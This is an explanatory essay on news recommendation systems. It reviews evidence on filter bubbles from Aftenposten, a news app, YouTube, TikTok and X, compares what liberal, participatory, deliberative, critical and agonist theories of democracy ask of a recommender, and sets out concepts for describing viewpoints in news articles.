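# News recommendation for a diversity of opinion: detecting viewpoints, balancing them, and the case for deliberative democracy

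## How news recommenders choose articles, and whether they create filter bubbles

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news articles for a reader, often tailoring them to that person. News sites, apps and social media platforms use recommenders because they carry far more news each day than anyone could read. Most recommenders rank articles by how likely the reader is to open them. Some researchers and publishers also want recommenders to serve a civic purpose by detecting each article's viewpoint (the position or interpretation of an issue that its text conveys) and showing each reader a range of viewpoints. Many of them appeal to deliberative democracy, a family of theories in which political decisions get their legitimacy from citizens giving one another reasons and listening to people who disagree.

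The case for diverse news recommenders often starts from a fear that personalisation shows people only what they already like or think. If the fear is well founded, a diverse recommender would help correct an existing problem, but if it is exaggerated, the proposal needs another justification. Judging whether the fear is justified takes some knowledge of how articles reach readers' screens.

### From candidate pool to front page

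*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aftenposten, Norway's leading newspaper, fills its mobile front page. Three of the six authors work at Schibsted, which owns the newspaper. Editors first select by hand the candidate pool, the articles the recommender can choose from at a given moment. They follow house rules that guarantee, for example, a minimum number of opinion articles. Editors also place the first four articles on the page themselves, and three or four more further down. Software fills most of the remaining slots.

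To rank the articles in the pool, the software gives each one three scores between 0 and 100. The popularity score reflects recent clicks. The recency score combines the time of publication with a news value that journalists assign when they publish. The performance score reflects the article's click-through rate on the front page, the share of its appearances on a screen that led to a click. Until Aftenposten began to experiment with personalisation in 2023, the software ranked articles by a weighted average of the three scores (50, 25 and 25 per cent), so every reader got the same order. The personalised formula adds a fourth score, which estimates how relevant the article is to Ingrid. This score has a weight of 20 per cent, and the other weights fall to 40, 20 and 20. Invented scores for two articles show the effect.

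| Article | Popularity | Recency | Performance | Personal score for Ingrid | Result, old formula | Result, personalised formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City budget | 80 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Skiing feature | 60 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 60 | 67 |

Under the old formula, the budget story ranks above the skiing feature for everybody, but on Ingrid's personalised page the skiing feature ranks higher. The personal score can add at most 20 points, so an article that trails another by more than 25 points on the general average cannot rank above it.

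Two methods can supply the personal score. Content-based filtering compares the words and topics of a new article with those of the articles Ingrid has opened before. Collaborative filtering ignores the text and looks for people with similar habits, so if subscribers who read much the same things as Ingrid also opened the skiing feature, its score for her goes up. Aftenposten uses a collaborative technique called matrix factorisation. The clicks can be laid out in a table with a row for each subscriber, a column for each article and a mark wherever a subscriber clicked, which leaves most cells empty. The software searches for a short list of numbers for each subscriber and another for each article, such that multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products comes close to the recorded clicks. The same calculation then predicts the values of the empty cells. Aftenposten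 repeats the whole procedure every three hours, using the last 21 days of subscribers' behaviour.

Neither method represents viewpoints. Two columns for and against a wind farm share most of their vocabulary, so content-based filtering tends to treat them as near-duplicates. Collaborative filtering may well separate them if different people read them, but it will then recommend to Ingrid the column that similar readers prefer. It also works poorly for articles that nobody has clicked yet. Google had this problem with the collaborative system it described for Google News in 2007, which was slow to pick up new stories and often recommended entertainment news to people who had never read any. In 2010 its engineers added a model of each reader's own interests. Many systems in use combine the two methods in this way.

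When Ingrid taps on the skiing feature, the recommender logs the tap. The next recalculation raises the scores of other articles that readers of skiing stories open, so her page the next day shows slightly more of them. The fear of filter bubbles is based on this feedback loop.

### Clicks and reading time

Publishers optimise for clicks partly because clicks are plentiful and arrive within minutes. They also use engagement as a proxy for revenue, assuming that subscribers who read more are less likely to cancel. Personalisation does raise clicks. In the 2007 Google test, personalised lists drew 38 per cent more clicks than a list of recently popular stories. At Forbes.com, the best of twenty methods beat a popularity ranking by 37 per cent, but this raised the click-through rate only from about 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. In Google's 2010 test, clicks on the recommended stories rose by 30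 per cent but the click-through rate for the whole page did not rise, so the recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other parts of the page.

Aftenposten ran its own test for 34 days from 30 November 2023, splitting about 58,000 subscribers at random between the old formula and the personalised one. The click-through rate rose from 52.4 to 60.1 per cent, a relative gain of 14.6 per cent. Clicks per subscriber rose by only 1.2 per cent, while the number of articles that appeared on each subscriber's screen fell by 11.7 per cent, because people found something to open sooner and then scrolled less.

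A click shows only that someone opened an article. In a Japanese study that Holzleitner and colleagues review, low-quality articles in the country's most popular news app often drew many clicks, but readers were less likely to finish them. Some publishers therefore also log how far readers scroll and how long they spend on an article. At Aftenposten, both measures barely changed, with subscribers reading about 49 per cent of an opened article under either formula and spending 105 seconds on it instead of 103. Longer reading would still not prove that people got what they wanted from the news. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed the feeds of 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), and call engagement, at best, an indirect proxy for the values that users state.

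### The filter bubble and its rivals

The activist Eli Pariser named the filter bubble hypothesis in his book *The Filter Bubble* (2011). A filter bubble is a supposed state in which personalisation shows people only what they already like or agree with. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised a related worry, most recently in *#Republic* (2017), that getting information from like-minded sources makes citizens more polarised.

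A narrow news diet can have causes other than filter bubbles. Selective exposure is people's own tendency to choose content that agrees with them, as when a reader buys only one party's newspaper. In an echo chamber, a person's friends and the accounts they follow tend to share that person's opinions and repeat them. *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube* (2021) separates these two from filter bubbles and says that echo chambers and filter bubbles have both deepened ideological division, but later experiments make this hard to maintain as a general claim. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, also distinguish rabbit holes, in which recommendations become one-sided and steadily more extreme.

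A publisher can fix a filter bubble by changing how it ranks articles, but if the cause is selective exposure, a reader will scroll past the opposing column that the new ranking shows. A narrow list of recommendations could come from either cause, so it isn't enough to show that a filter bubble exists. Researchers need to compare the list with what the same person would have seen without personalisation, such as an editor's page, a chronological feed, or the recommendations for an account with no history.

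### News sites

In an early comparison, Judith Möller and colleagues (2018) found that a recommender could produce lists about as diverse as those of human editors. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues cite that result in *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), but rightly caution that such studies assess particular algorithmic designs. The more recent Aftenposten test, on a live page with real subscribers, also suggests that personalisation need not reduce diversity. The software showed 245 different articles on an average day under the personalised formula, against 142 under the old one. The mix of newspaper sections also became slightly more even. Its Gini index, which is 0 when all sections receive equal shares and approaches 1 when one section takes everything, fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles shown and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles opened.

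These numbers describe the subscribers as a group, though, and a filter bubble affects individuals. If half the subscribers saw only sport and the other half only culture, the group's mix would look balanced even though each person had a narrow page. A more even mix can also hide losses that matter to a newspaper with a democratic mission. Among the ten sections shown most often, local news from Oslo fell from third place to eighth, and politics dropped out while football came in. Debate and commentary moved up, but nobody measured whether the debate pieces that Ingrid saw were on one side or on several.

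Aftenposten's figures show that personalisation may control little of a real news page. Editors choose the pool of articles and fill seven or eight of the positions, including the top four. In the remaining positions, a reader's history accounts for a fifth of the ranking. The newspaper deliberately kept this weight low because a higher one could make readers miss important news outside their habits.

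Even a personalised list may matter less than its designers assume. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined logs from a mobile news app from January to June 2026, covering 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. For 11,440 of those clicks, Park could look up the recommendation list that the app had generated for the same person that day. Only 11.3 per cent of them fell on an article in the list. An equally long list drawn at random from the articles the app recommended to anyone that day would have included 9.1 per cent. People mostly reached articles by other routes, mainly headline areas, which accounted for 65.4 per cent of clicks. Park could not tell from the logs whether users had seen the list before clicking, so its true influence could be smaller still.

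Park also found that the largest news category made up 37 per cent of recommended items and 69 per cent of clicks. Part of this gap arises because a person who clicks five times cannot cover as many categories as a list of a hundred articles. When Park cut the lists to the same size as each user's clicks, most of the difference in how evenly they covered the categories disappeared. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the most-read category's share of clicks was still about 7 percentage points larger than the top category's share of the matched lists. On this app, then, the range of topics narrowed between recommendation and click. This fits selective exposure, although Park blames neither the users nor the software alone, since the app's layout also steers people. The categories are topics such as sport or politics, and the data contain no labels for viewpoints.

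### YouTube

Much of the public alarm concerned YouTube. In a 2018 newspaper essay, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described a system that leads viewers towards ever more extreme videos. In 2020 Manoel Ribeiro and colleagues found that a substantial share of recommendations led from moderately extreme channels to far-right ones, though none led there directly from mainstream media. Their method could not separate the effect of the software from the tastes of the viewers. Later work separated the two better. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent audits have found no extremist rabbit holes and only very mild ideological narrowing, and that in experiments with automated accounts the recommender steered viewers with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Homa Hosseinmardi, the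 paper's second author, also led those experiments. The paper notes that researchers still dispute whether the system leans to one political side.

Audits of this sort don't measure how recommendations affect viewers. To test the effects of a slanted feed, Liu and colleagues built a working imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 American participants in all. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then picked the next one from four recommendations, for up to five videos. The videos and recommendations came from YouTube, and the researchers altered only the mix. A slanted version offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the other side, while a balanced version offered two from each side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

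Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Opinions hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), but the only shifts found were of 0.03 and 0.05 towards the conservative end, both in the third experiment after conservative opening videos. Affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the other political side, did not change consistently either. The fourth experiment removed choice and imitated a rabbit hole by showing a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The escalation made no detectable difference.

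Liu and colleagues caution that a single sitting cannot stand in for years of viewing, and that their samples were too small to reveal effects on a small, susceptible minority. The recommendations also did not draw on any participant's own history. The slanted condition was mild, since every set of four videos included one opposing video, whereas the filter bubbles people fear include none. Selective exposure appeared in every version of the feed, with committed participants picking videos from their own side 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by chance.

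A platform can also skew the news it recommends to viewers it has no data on. Figeac and colleagues sent automated browsers with no viewing history to the news section of French YouTube from 17 January to 10 April 2022, during the presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, a browser opened a random video from the section and let autoplay choose four more, and the researchers recorded 1.31 million recommendations. The recommendations favoured YouTube's own creators over established news organisations, with newspapers and radio stations faring worst, and gave disproportionate prominence to politicians of the far left and far right. This skew cannot be a filter bubble, because the browsers had no history to filter by. Every new viewer would see it, even if personalisation were banned. The data are more than four years old, and YouTube may have changed its software since.

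### TikTok and X

The bubble hypothesis has its strongest support on TikTok, whose main feed depends almost entirely on recommendation. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia over 27 weeks of the campaign. Most of the accounts first watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party. The researchers then recorded what TikTok recommended to all the accounts, more than 280,000 videos. Partisan accounts received more content for their own side than neutral accounts did, as the hypothesis predicts. But Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more matching content than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2 per cent, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at 5.8 per cent. Likes, views and follower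 counts did not explain the gap. The researchers could classify only videos with an English transcript, which were under a quarter of the distinct videos they collected.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found that personalisation depended heavily on the subject. The audit ran 68 accounts in September 2025 and January 2026. A large language model (LLM), a general AI system trained on text, judged whether each video matched the account's assigned interest and stance. The account then watched, liked and bookmarked every match and skipped the rest. Accounts interested in US politics soon had feeds that were 60 to 80 per cent political, overwhelmingly from the side they had started on. Accounts interested in climate videos, whether for or against climate action, were shown six of them in 15 days. Their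 feeds filled instead with cooking videos, a neutral subject that they also watched when it came up. Four further accounts, which followed both sides of US politics equally, received mostly videos opposed to the right. This tilt in early 2026 was the opposite of the one in 2024, and Pecher and colleagues think the change may reflect events in the United States at the time. Real users don't respond to videos this consistently, so the TikTok figures are best read as what the system does for its most single-minded user.

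The strongest evidence on real users comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic ones. The algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents, and from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats. Democrats therefore saw slightly more from the other side, the opposite of what a filter bubble would produce.

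Even so, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, with no change in affective polarisation. Moving people off the algorithmic feed did not undo the shift. Gauthier and colleagues trace this to the accounts people follow: users who tried the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those accounts after leaving it. In an influential earlier experiment, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and detected no effect on users' political attitudes. Because that experiment switched the algorithms off after years of use, it may have missed the effects they had when they were new.

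### The case for diversity when bubbles are weak

There is little evidence that readers of news sites need more diverse recommendations to escape filter bubbles. Aftenposten's recommender had only a modest influence on what Ingrid saw, and users of Park's app read a narrower range of articles than it recommended. Social feeds have clearer faults, but often these are that the feed favors one political side or that activists and entertainers displace journalism. Giving each user a more varied list would not necessarily correct either fault. Many readers are not in the bubbles that advocates promise diverse recommendation will free them from.

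Personalisation on news pages has mild effects partly because editors limit it, and a publisher that raised its weight from 20 to 80 per cent might get different results. Ghasemian and colleagues found that an LLM told only to personalise YouTube's lists narrowed their ideological range. Neither Holzleitner and colleagues nor Park measured viewpoints, so a reader who sees articles from many sections could still be getting one side of every argument. These are reasons to monitor the software, but they do not show that it is already doing damage.

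The stronger argument for a diverse recommender is what it could add. Even without a filter bubble, a page can offer few arguments if everyone gets the same popular stories and those stories all treat the wind farm as a question of cost. Removing extremes does not solve this. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) reports a user study in which people could see and adjust the political interests a news recommender had inferred about them. Many moved their settings from an extreme to the centre, and the articles they then received were less politically diverse than before. Software that steers readers towards moderate news may therefore reduce the variety of views they see.

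Diversity is harder to argue for in one respect when the argument rests on its benefits rather than on repairing a harm. The natural target for repairing a harm is the situation before it. Without that target, advocates have to say which viewpoints readers should see, how often, and for what purpose. Their answers depend on their theory of democracy.

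## What different theories of democracy ask of a news recommender

Theories of democracy disagree about what citizens should know and do, and so about which news they should see. Much of the research on diverse recommenders draws its account of these disagreements from Natali Helberger's *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), which argues that recommenders are not inherently good or bad for democracy, and that diversity is worth having for the democratic purpose it serves. In her account, the news media inform citizens and provide a public forum where people encounter one another's ideas. Personalisation can help inform people by fitting the news to their interests and knowledge, but it can also weaken the forum, because people who have read different things have less to discuss. Theorists will therefore judge the same recommendations differently depending on which of these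 roles they care about more.

Helberger works out three theories in detail (liberal, participatory and deliberative) and only sketches a fourth, the critical. In *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, including Helberger, give all four equal treatment and derive measurable targets from them. They do not rank the theories, but say that a publisher should choose one that suits its mission and judge its recommender by that choice. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) still lists the same four as sources of the norms that a recommender might serve.

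### Four kinds of good citizen

Liberal theorists expect the least of citizens. Groups and parties compete for power, and citizens control them mainly by voting. A good citizen respects other people's rights and knows enough at election time to pick the party that best represents her. Otherwise she may ignore politics, and a recommender may show her only entertainment if she prefers it. Helberger borrows the political scientist John Zaller's comparison of the media's duty to that of a burglar alarm, which sounds only when something needs attention. A liberal recommender follows each reader's tastes in subject, style and difficulty, and adds the main political issues before an election. It may give popular opinions more room than unpopular ones, as long as it does not deliberately exclude any. Helberger allows this freedom only if readers can control the settings, have their privacy protected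 and can find political news elsewhere, and if nobody uses the software to manipulate them. A feed that maximises clicks can easily fail these conditions, since clicks are a poor record of what people want on reflection.

Participatory theorists want citizens to take part in governing themselves. They think a good citizen puts the common good above her private interests and must take an interest in politics. Editors would use the recommender to draw attention to what people ought to know. Readers should see the same topics, but the articles can differ so that the difficulty suits each reader. The recommender might nudge somebody who mostly reads celebrity news towards politics. The tone can be empathetic or rousing, because the aim is to get people involved. The recommendations should also reflect the main opinions in society, though Helberger is not consistent about how. Her text lists equality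 instead of proportionality among the participatory values, but her summary table calls for proportional representation. Vrijenhoek and colleagues choose proportional representation, so more common opinions get a larger share.

Deliberative theorists hold that people form and revise their opinions by comparing them with other people's, so a good citizen gives reasons, listens to objections and stays open to changing her mind. On this view, a recommender should concentrate on the topics at the centre of public debate and give competing opinions equal room, in an impartial and rational tone. Helberger would add commentary, background and articles that weigh several positions. She would also have software that has inferred a reader's opinions look for arguments the reader has not met, instead of more of what the reader already reads. A list of recommendations is then diverse if it challenges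 the particular person reading it.

Critical theorists object that calm, reasonable debate favours the people who already set the standard for what sounds reasonable. To them, a good citizen seeks out the people whom the debate leaves out and asks why they are left out. The recommender should give prominence to marginalised groups and unpopular views, and make room for anger, personal stories and provocation. Helberger doubts that such a recommender would develop under normal market conditions but thinks it could suit campaign groups or public broadcasters.

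Whether a filter bubble is harmful depends on the theory of democracy. Helberger suggests that a liberal could welcome an "expertise bubble" in which someone reads only about energy policy and comes to know it very well. A participatory or critical theorist might defend a space where members of a marginalised group talk mostly to each other and gain the confidence to speak in public. Only deliberative theorists have reason to object to nearly every filter bubble, because deliberation needs the opposing views that a bubble leaves out.

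### One flight tax, four lists

Suppose parliament is debating a tax on domestic flights to cut emissions. Ingrid's newspaper has published 60 articles that take a position on it, of which 30 support the tax, 20 oppose it, and 10 argue for exempting remote northern districts, where people fly to reach a hospital. Most of those 10 are by residents of the districts, who seldom appear in the national press. Ingrid mostly reads about skiing, but she has also opened a few columns in favour of the tax. The recommender has six places to fill on her page.

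| Model | What fills the six places | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Five articles on skiing and travel, one short report on the tax (more before an election) | Whatever Ingrid prefers |
| Participatory | Three for the tax, two against, one for the exemption | Varied, accessible, encouraging readers to take part |
| Deliberative | Two for the tax, two against, two for the exemption | Impartial and reasoned |
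| Critical | One for the tax, two against, three for the exemption | Personal, emotional, provocative |

The participatory list matches the proportions among the 60 articles, while the deliberative list does not depend on them. The critical list reverses them, which is one simple way to carry out what Vrijenhoek and colleagues call an inverse target. No set of six articles can meet all three targets, and a longer list would not help, because the models call for different proportions. They also call for different styles. A resident's furious account of a cancelled hospital flight would be among the best items on the critical list, and a participatory editor might use it to stir readers into writing to their representatives, but it has the wrong tone for a deliberative list by the standards that Helberger and her colleagues set.

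Some of the demands overlap. Participatory and deliberative editors both want everyone to see that parliament is debating the tax, whereas a liberal editor accepts that Ingrid may barely notice. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) describes a system, A2CG, whose operators can shift its selection from one democratic ideal towards another without retraining it, though somebody still has to decide how far to shift it.

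The deliberative model also has two aims that can conflict, challenging readers and giving every position equal room. Ingrid has already read several columns in favour of the tax. If her list is to challenge her, as Helberger proposes, it should now lean against the tax, while a neighbour who dislikes the tax should get a list that leans in favour. If every position is to get equal room, both readers should get two articles for the tax and two against. Vrijenhoek and colleagues allow the balance to hold across all recommendations, so each list need not cover the full range. Challenging lists could pass that test, but so could lists that gave supporters of the tax only supportive articles and opponents only hostile ones, provided the totals came out even. A publisher that wants deliberation therefore has to look at what each person has read as well as at the totals.

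### What deliberation requires and what a list can supply

Jürgen Habermas, the best-known deliberative theorist, starts from a problem of legitimacy in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022). Modern states can no longer claim that God appointed their rulers, and their citizens do not share one religion or world view. The procedure that leads to a decision can still make it acceptable. That procedure must include everyone the decision may affect, as equals, and the decision must depend on a prior exchange of arguments for and against. People who lose the vote then have some grounds for thinking that the result is reasonable as well as popular.

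Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as mutual communication in which people weigh their preferences, values and interests on matters of common concern. Theorists add different requirements. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) quotes a common summary, that discussion should be inclusive, rational-critical, reciprocal and respectful, and says that theorists have long wanted an exchange "of all, with all" before a decision. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, say that people who want to impose a decision on their fellow citizens owe them reasons they can understand.

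A list of articles can supply reasons, but including a mixture of positions does not guarantee that it will. A report that the transport minister supports the flight tax and the airlines oppose it covers two sides but contains no argument for either. To serve deliberation, the recommender would have to find articles containing arguments that someone like Ingrid can follow.

A list can less easily supply answers to those reasons. One columnist may argue that the tax will cut emissions and the next that it will raise fares, without either answering the other. An editor can commission a reply, and software could place a rebuttal beside the article it rebuts. Ingrid would then follow an exchange between two other people, but she still could not question them, and nobody would ask her to defend her own opinion. Helberger suggests adding features that let readers comment and debate, but these go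 beyond recommendation and bring other problems, such as abuse.

Giving each position two places out of six does not achieve equal standing, because equal standing is a relation between people. Bächtiger and colleagues describe how theorists moved away from an early ideal of equal influence, because it would give a bad argument the same weight as a good one. Theorists now tend to ask that everyone have an equal opportunity to influence the outcome. That opportunity depends on education, money and access to the press, which come into play before the recommender ranks anything. If nobody in the northern districts has the time or contacts to write for Ingrid's newspaper, the recommender has no articles of theirs to select. Vrijenhoek and colleagues concede that a recommender can do little with a poor pool of articles. Whether unequal positions deserve equal room is a separate dispute.

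A list of recommendations can only give Ingrid an occasion to revise her view, and the willingness to do so has to come from her. Helberger hopes that meeting unfamiliar ideas will make people more open to dialogue, but this is a psychological prediction and needs evidence. Exposure to several views is at most a precondition of deliberation, and it need not come from the recommender, since Ingrid may hear the case against the tax from a colleague at lunch.

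In Habermas's own account, the recommender has a more modest role that it could fill. He does not expect the whole population to deliberate in the full sense. Rules that force people to answer each other exist mainly in parliaments and courts, while debate in the media prepares citizens for a vote that each casts alone. Journalists contribute by sifting the claims of parties and lobbies into topics and arguments that voters can weigh. A list that showed most readers the main arguments about the flight tax before an election would help with this, even if the readers never spoke to each other. But this depends on people sharing a debate, and Habermas feared that digital media were breaking it into closed circles. If each subscriber got six excellent articles on a different subject, the articles would not prepare them for the same vote.

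His account also supports the calm tone less than the recommender literature assumes. Helberger, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues, say the deliberative list should favour rational, impartial writing, although both also mention a diversity of emotions. Bächtiger and colleagues report that deliberative theorists have largely widened their ideal from "reasons" to "relevant considerations", which include testimony, storytelling and appeals to feeling. One motive was fairness, since formal argument comes more easily to people with more education. By this later standard, the furious account of the hospital flight belongs on the deliberative list, because it tells Ingrid something about the tax that a table of emissions would not.

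### Conflict that does not end in agreement

Another group of theorists, the agonists, think the deliberative model misunderstands more about politics than its tone. Their name comes from the Greek word for a contest, and their leading exponent is the political theorist Chantal Mouffe. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (Sax, 2022) applies her work to news recommenders, which researchers had mostly designed around liberal and deliberative ideals.

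Mouffe holds that some political conflicts have no rational solution. Liberty and equality are both founding principles of modern democracy, and more of one can mean less of the other. Any settlement between them favours somebody. When people present a settlement as the outcome of reason, they hide the choice behind it and make opponents look unreasonable. On this view, even if a list of six measured articles on the flight tax includes every position, it may present a struggle over who should give up what as a technical question with a sensible answer.

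Agonists want conflict with limits. Mouffe distinguishes antagonism, in which each side sees the other as an enemy to exclude or destroy, from agonism, in which the sides are adversaries who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part. Sax therefore rejects simply showing readers more provocative content, because a feed full of provocation on immigration or vaccines could turn adversaries into enemies. He considers software that would estimate how much provocation each reader can take before this happens, but says nobody can yet do this reliably. He also proposes that readers be able to inspect and dispute the recommender as well as the news. Whoever runs the recommender decides what counts as acceptable conflict, usually out of readers' sight, and the search for better diversity measures encourages publishers to collect more data about readers.

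Deliberative theorists reply that Mouffe attacks a position few of them now hold. Sax notes that other scholars dispute her portrait of them. In 2022 Habermas wrote that consensus in the public sphere is unattainable, and that people argue more fiercely because they believe they are right. "To argue is to contradict," he says. He presupposes agreement only on constitutional principles, which give outvoted minorities a reason to accept defeat for the time being. Bächtiger and colleagues likewise describe a shift from consensus as the general goal towards clarifying conflicts and reaching fair compromises where interests really differ. Habermas also draws Mouffe's distinction in nearly her terms, asking citizens to treat political adversaries as opponents and no longer as enemies.

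The reply rebuts the charge that deliberation must end in agreement, but Habermas still thinks that argument can bring people closer to correct solutions, and Mouffe denies that properly political questions have any. This difference matters less when designing a list, since both views support showing Ingrid the opposing arguments at full strength. An agonist would also want articles that state plainly who wins and who loses under the tax, and would be suspicious of a list in which every article balances all sides. That warning is useful even to a publisher who sides with Habermas, because software that rewards a neutral tone will tend to pick such articles.

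### Diversity as an assumed good

Theorists of all these schools argue for the kind of diversity they want, but many designers do not, according to *Diversifying for Democracy* (Hartley and Petrucci, 2024). The review analyses how 57 articles on diversity in news recommenders, found in two databases and published between 2011 and August 2024, framed the problem. In articles up to 2018, computer scientists mostly recommended diversity to keep readers from getting bored with more of the same. Later articles presented it as a cure for filter bubbles and a support for democracy, but they seldom explained the link with democracy and usually reduced diversity to a mix of topics or of left-wing and right-wing views on a single site. The goals of the participatory and deliberative models, such as connecting citizens with one another or drawing them into public discussion, rarely appeared.

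They make two criticisms. The first is that diversity may not always be good. They quote Balázs Bodó and colleagues, who point out that it competes with other values, including simplicity, personal autonomy and personally relevant news. The second is that redesigning a site may not make people's reading more diverse. People do not necessarily read what a site shows them, and many already get varied news from several outlets. Someone who reads politics on one site and sport on another gains little if both start offering a bit of everything, and may stop using them.

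The criticism that diversity is assumed to be good fits many of the articles that cite Helberger for the general idea that recommenders have a democratic role and then measure the spread of topics. It does not apply to Helberger herself, who says that a narrow list can serve a liberal democracy well. Hartley and Petrucci give examples of each pattern but do not report how many of the 57 articles follow it, so it is hard to say how many the criticism fits. Their search term also favoured authors who already thought diversity worth building. Still, the assumption matters in practice because the benefits of diversity can conflict. The political scientist Diana Mutz, for example, has found that people who hear opposing views may take part in politics less, in which case the deliberative aim would conflict with the participatory one.

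The evidence for the second criticism is stronger. In Park's study of a news app's logs, only about one click in nine was on an article from that day's recommendation list. A publisher also cannot tell from its own logs whether Ingrid reads varied news elsewhere. She needs no help from this site if she does, but she may need a good deal if it is her only source of news.

Work published since 2024 partly answers the complaint that deliberative designs are missing. *D-RDW* (2025) presents what its developers call a first working version of Helberger's deliberative recommender. They set a target mix of article characteristics, which editors can adjust, and the software enforces that mix in each feed. This shows that engineers can build a recommender to a stated democratic norm. The deeper objection remains, because the system still only selects articles, and a mix of articles does not connect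 readers with one another.

Hartley and Petrucci also worry that "diversity by design" hands an editorial problem to computer scientists. At Aftenposten, editors choose the pool of articles and fill the top of the page, which suggests that a newsroom can keep much of the control. Researchers outside newsrooms have less choice because they depend on public collections of articles and clicks. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) examines which kinds of diversity such data can support, and warns that collecting more data is not always right. Detailed records of what marginalised groups read, which a critical recommender might need, could put those groups' privacy at risk.

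Relying on a left–right scale may undermine the models' goals the most. On the flight tax, the scale would probably place supporters on one side and opponents on the other. The northern residents, who accept the tax but want an exemption, could fall anywhere on it, and software that balanced left against right could leave out all ten of their articles.

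## What counts as a viewpoint in a news article

Software that sorts the 60 flight-tax articles into left and right could miss the ten by northern residents, so a newspaper that wants to keep them needs a finer definition of a viewpoint. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) reviewed 227 papers, mostly on language technology, and found 15 concepts that researchers use to describe the perspective of a text. Researchers sometimes use two of these terms for the same concept, or one term for two concepts. The choice of concept matters to Ingrid because a recommender that balances stances will pick different articles from one that balances frames.

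### One report, fifteen concepts

An ordinary news report, invented here, shows how the concepts differ. The reporter takes no side.

> Minister defends flight tax as patients protest
>
> About 200 people protested at the airport on Tuesday against a tax that would add 300 kroner to every domestic flight. "People who fly should help to pay for the railway," said the transport minister, who expects the tax to raise 2 billion kroner a year. "I fly to hospital every third week, and there is no train," said Marit Hansen, 61. "It's unfair that being ill costs more up here. The minister thinks everybody lives next to a station." Parliament votes in June.

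The table applies all 15 concepts to it, in the four groups that Daffara and colleagues propose, from most general to most specific.

| Group | Concept | Meaning | In the flight-tax report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and ideology | Values | Ideals that a person pursues | Shared responsibility (minister), equality (Hansen) |
| | Morals | A society's norms of right and wrong | Hansen appeals to fairness |
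| | Political ideology | A stable system of political ideas that a group shares | Two quotations are too little to tell |
| | Political leaning | A place on a political scale, usually left to right | None |
| | Ideological bias | Whether a text tilts towards any ideology, whichever it is | No clear tilt |
| Sentiment and stances | Stance | A position for, against or neutral towards a named target | On the tax: minister for, Hansen against, reporter neutral |
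| | Sentiment | A feeling or disposition towards something | Hansen resents the tax |
| | Polarity | The direction of a sentiment | Hansen's is negative |
| | Emotion | The specific feeling | Hansen's indignation |
| Topics and media frames | Topic | The subject matter | Transport, taxation |
| | Media frame | The aspect of an issue that a text makes salient | Cost, and who should bear it |
| Argumentation | Opinion | A belief about a target, with somebody who holds it | Hansen believes that the tax is unfair |
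| | Argument | Premises offered in support of a conclusion | Hansen must fly to hospital and has no train, so the tax is unfair |
| | Claim | A single assertion, such as a premise or a conclusion | "There is no train" |
| | Semantic frame | The pattern of roles in a described event, such as who does what to whom | The tax "adds" 300 kroner, and nobody appears as the one who charges it |

The report contains three stances towards the tax but one dominant frame, money, which everybody in it talks about. It has no single political leaning. Many people would place Hansen's opposition to a tax on the right, but many would place the reason for it, that sick people should not pay more because of where they live, on the left. Averaging the two would put the report in the centre, though nobody quoted in it holds a centrist view.

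The minister's leaning is also unclear. *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse* (2026) defines an ideology as made up of values, attitudes, beliefs and people's rationalisations of them, and excludes the stances people express. The minister may privately dislike the position she is defending as a compromise with another party. Daffara and colleagues describe an ideology as a combination of many positions on different subjects, so researchers can use stances as evidence of it. Under either definition, one stance on one tax is probably weak evidence of a person's ideology.

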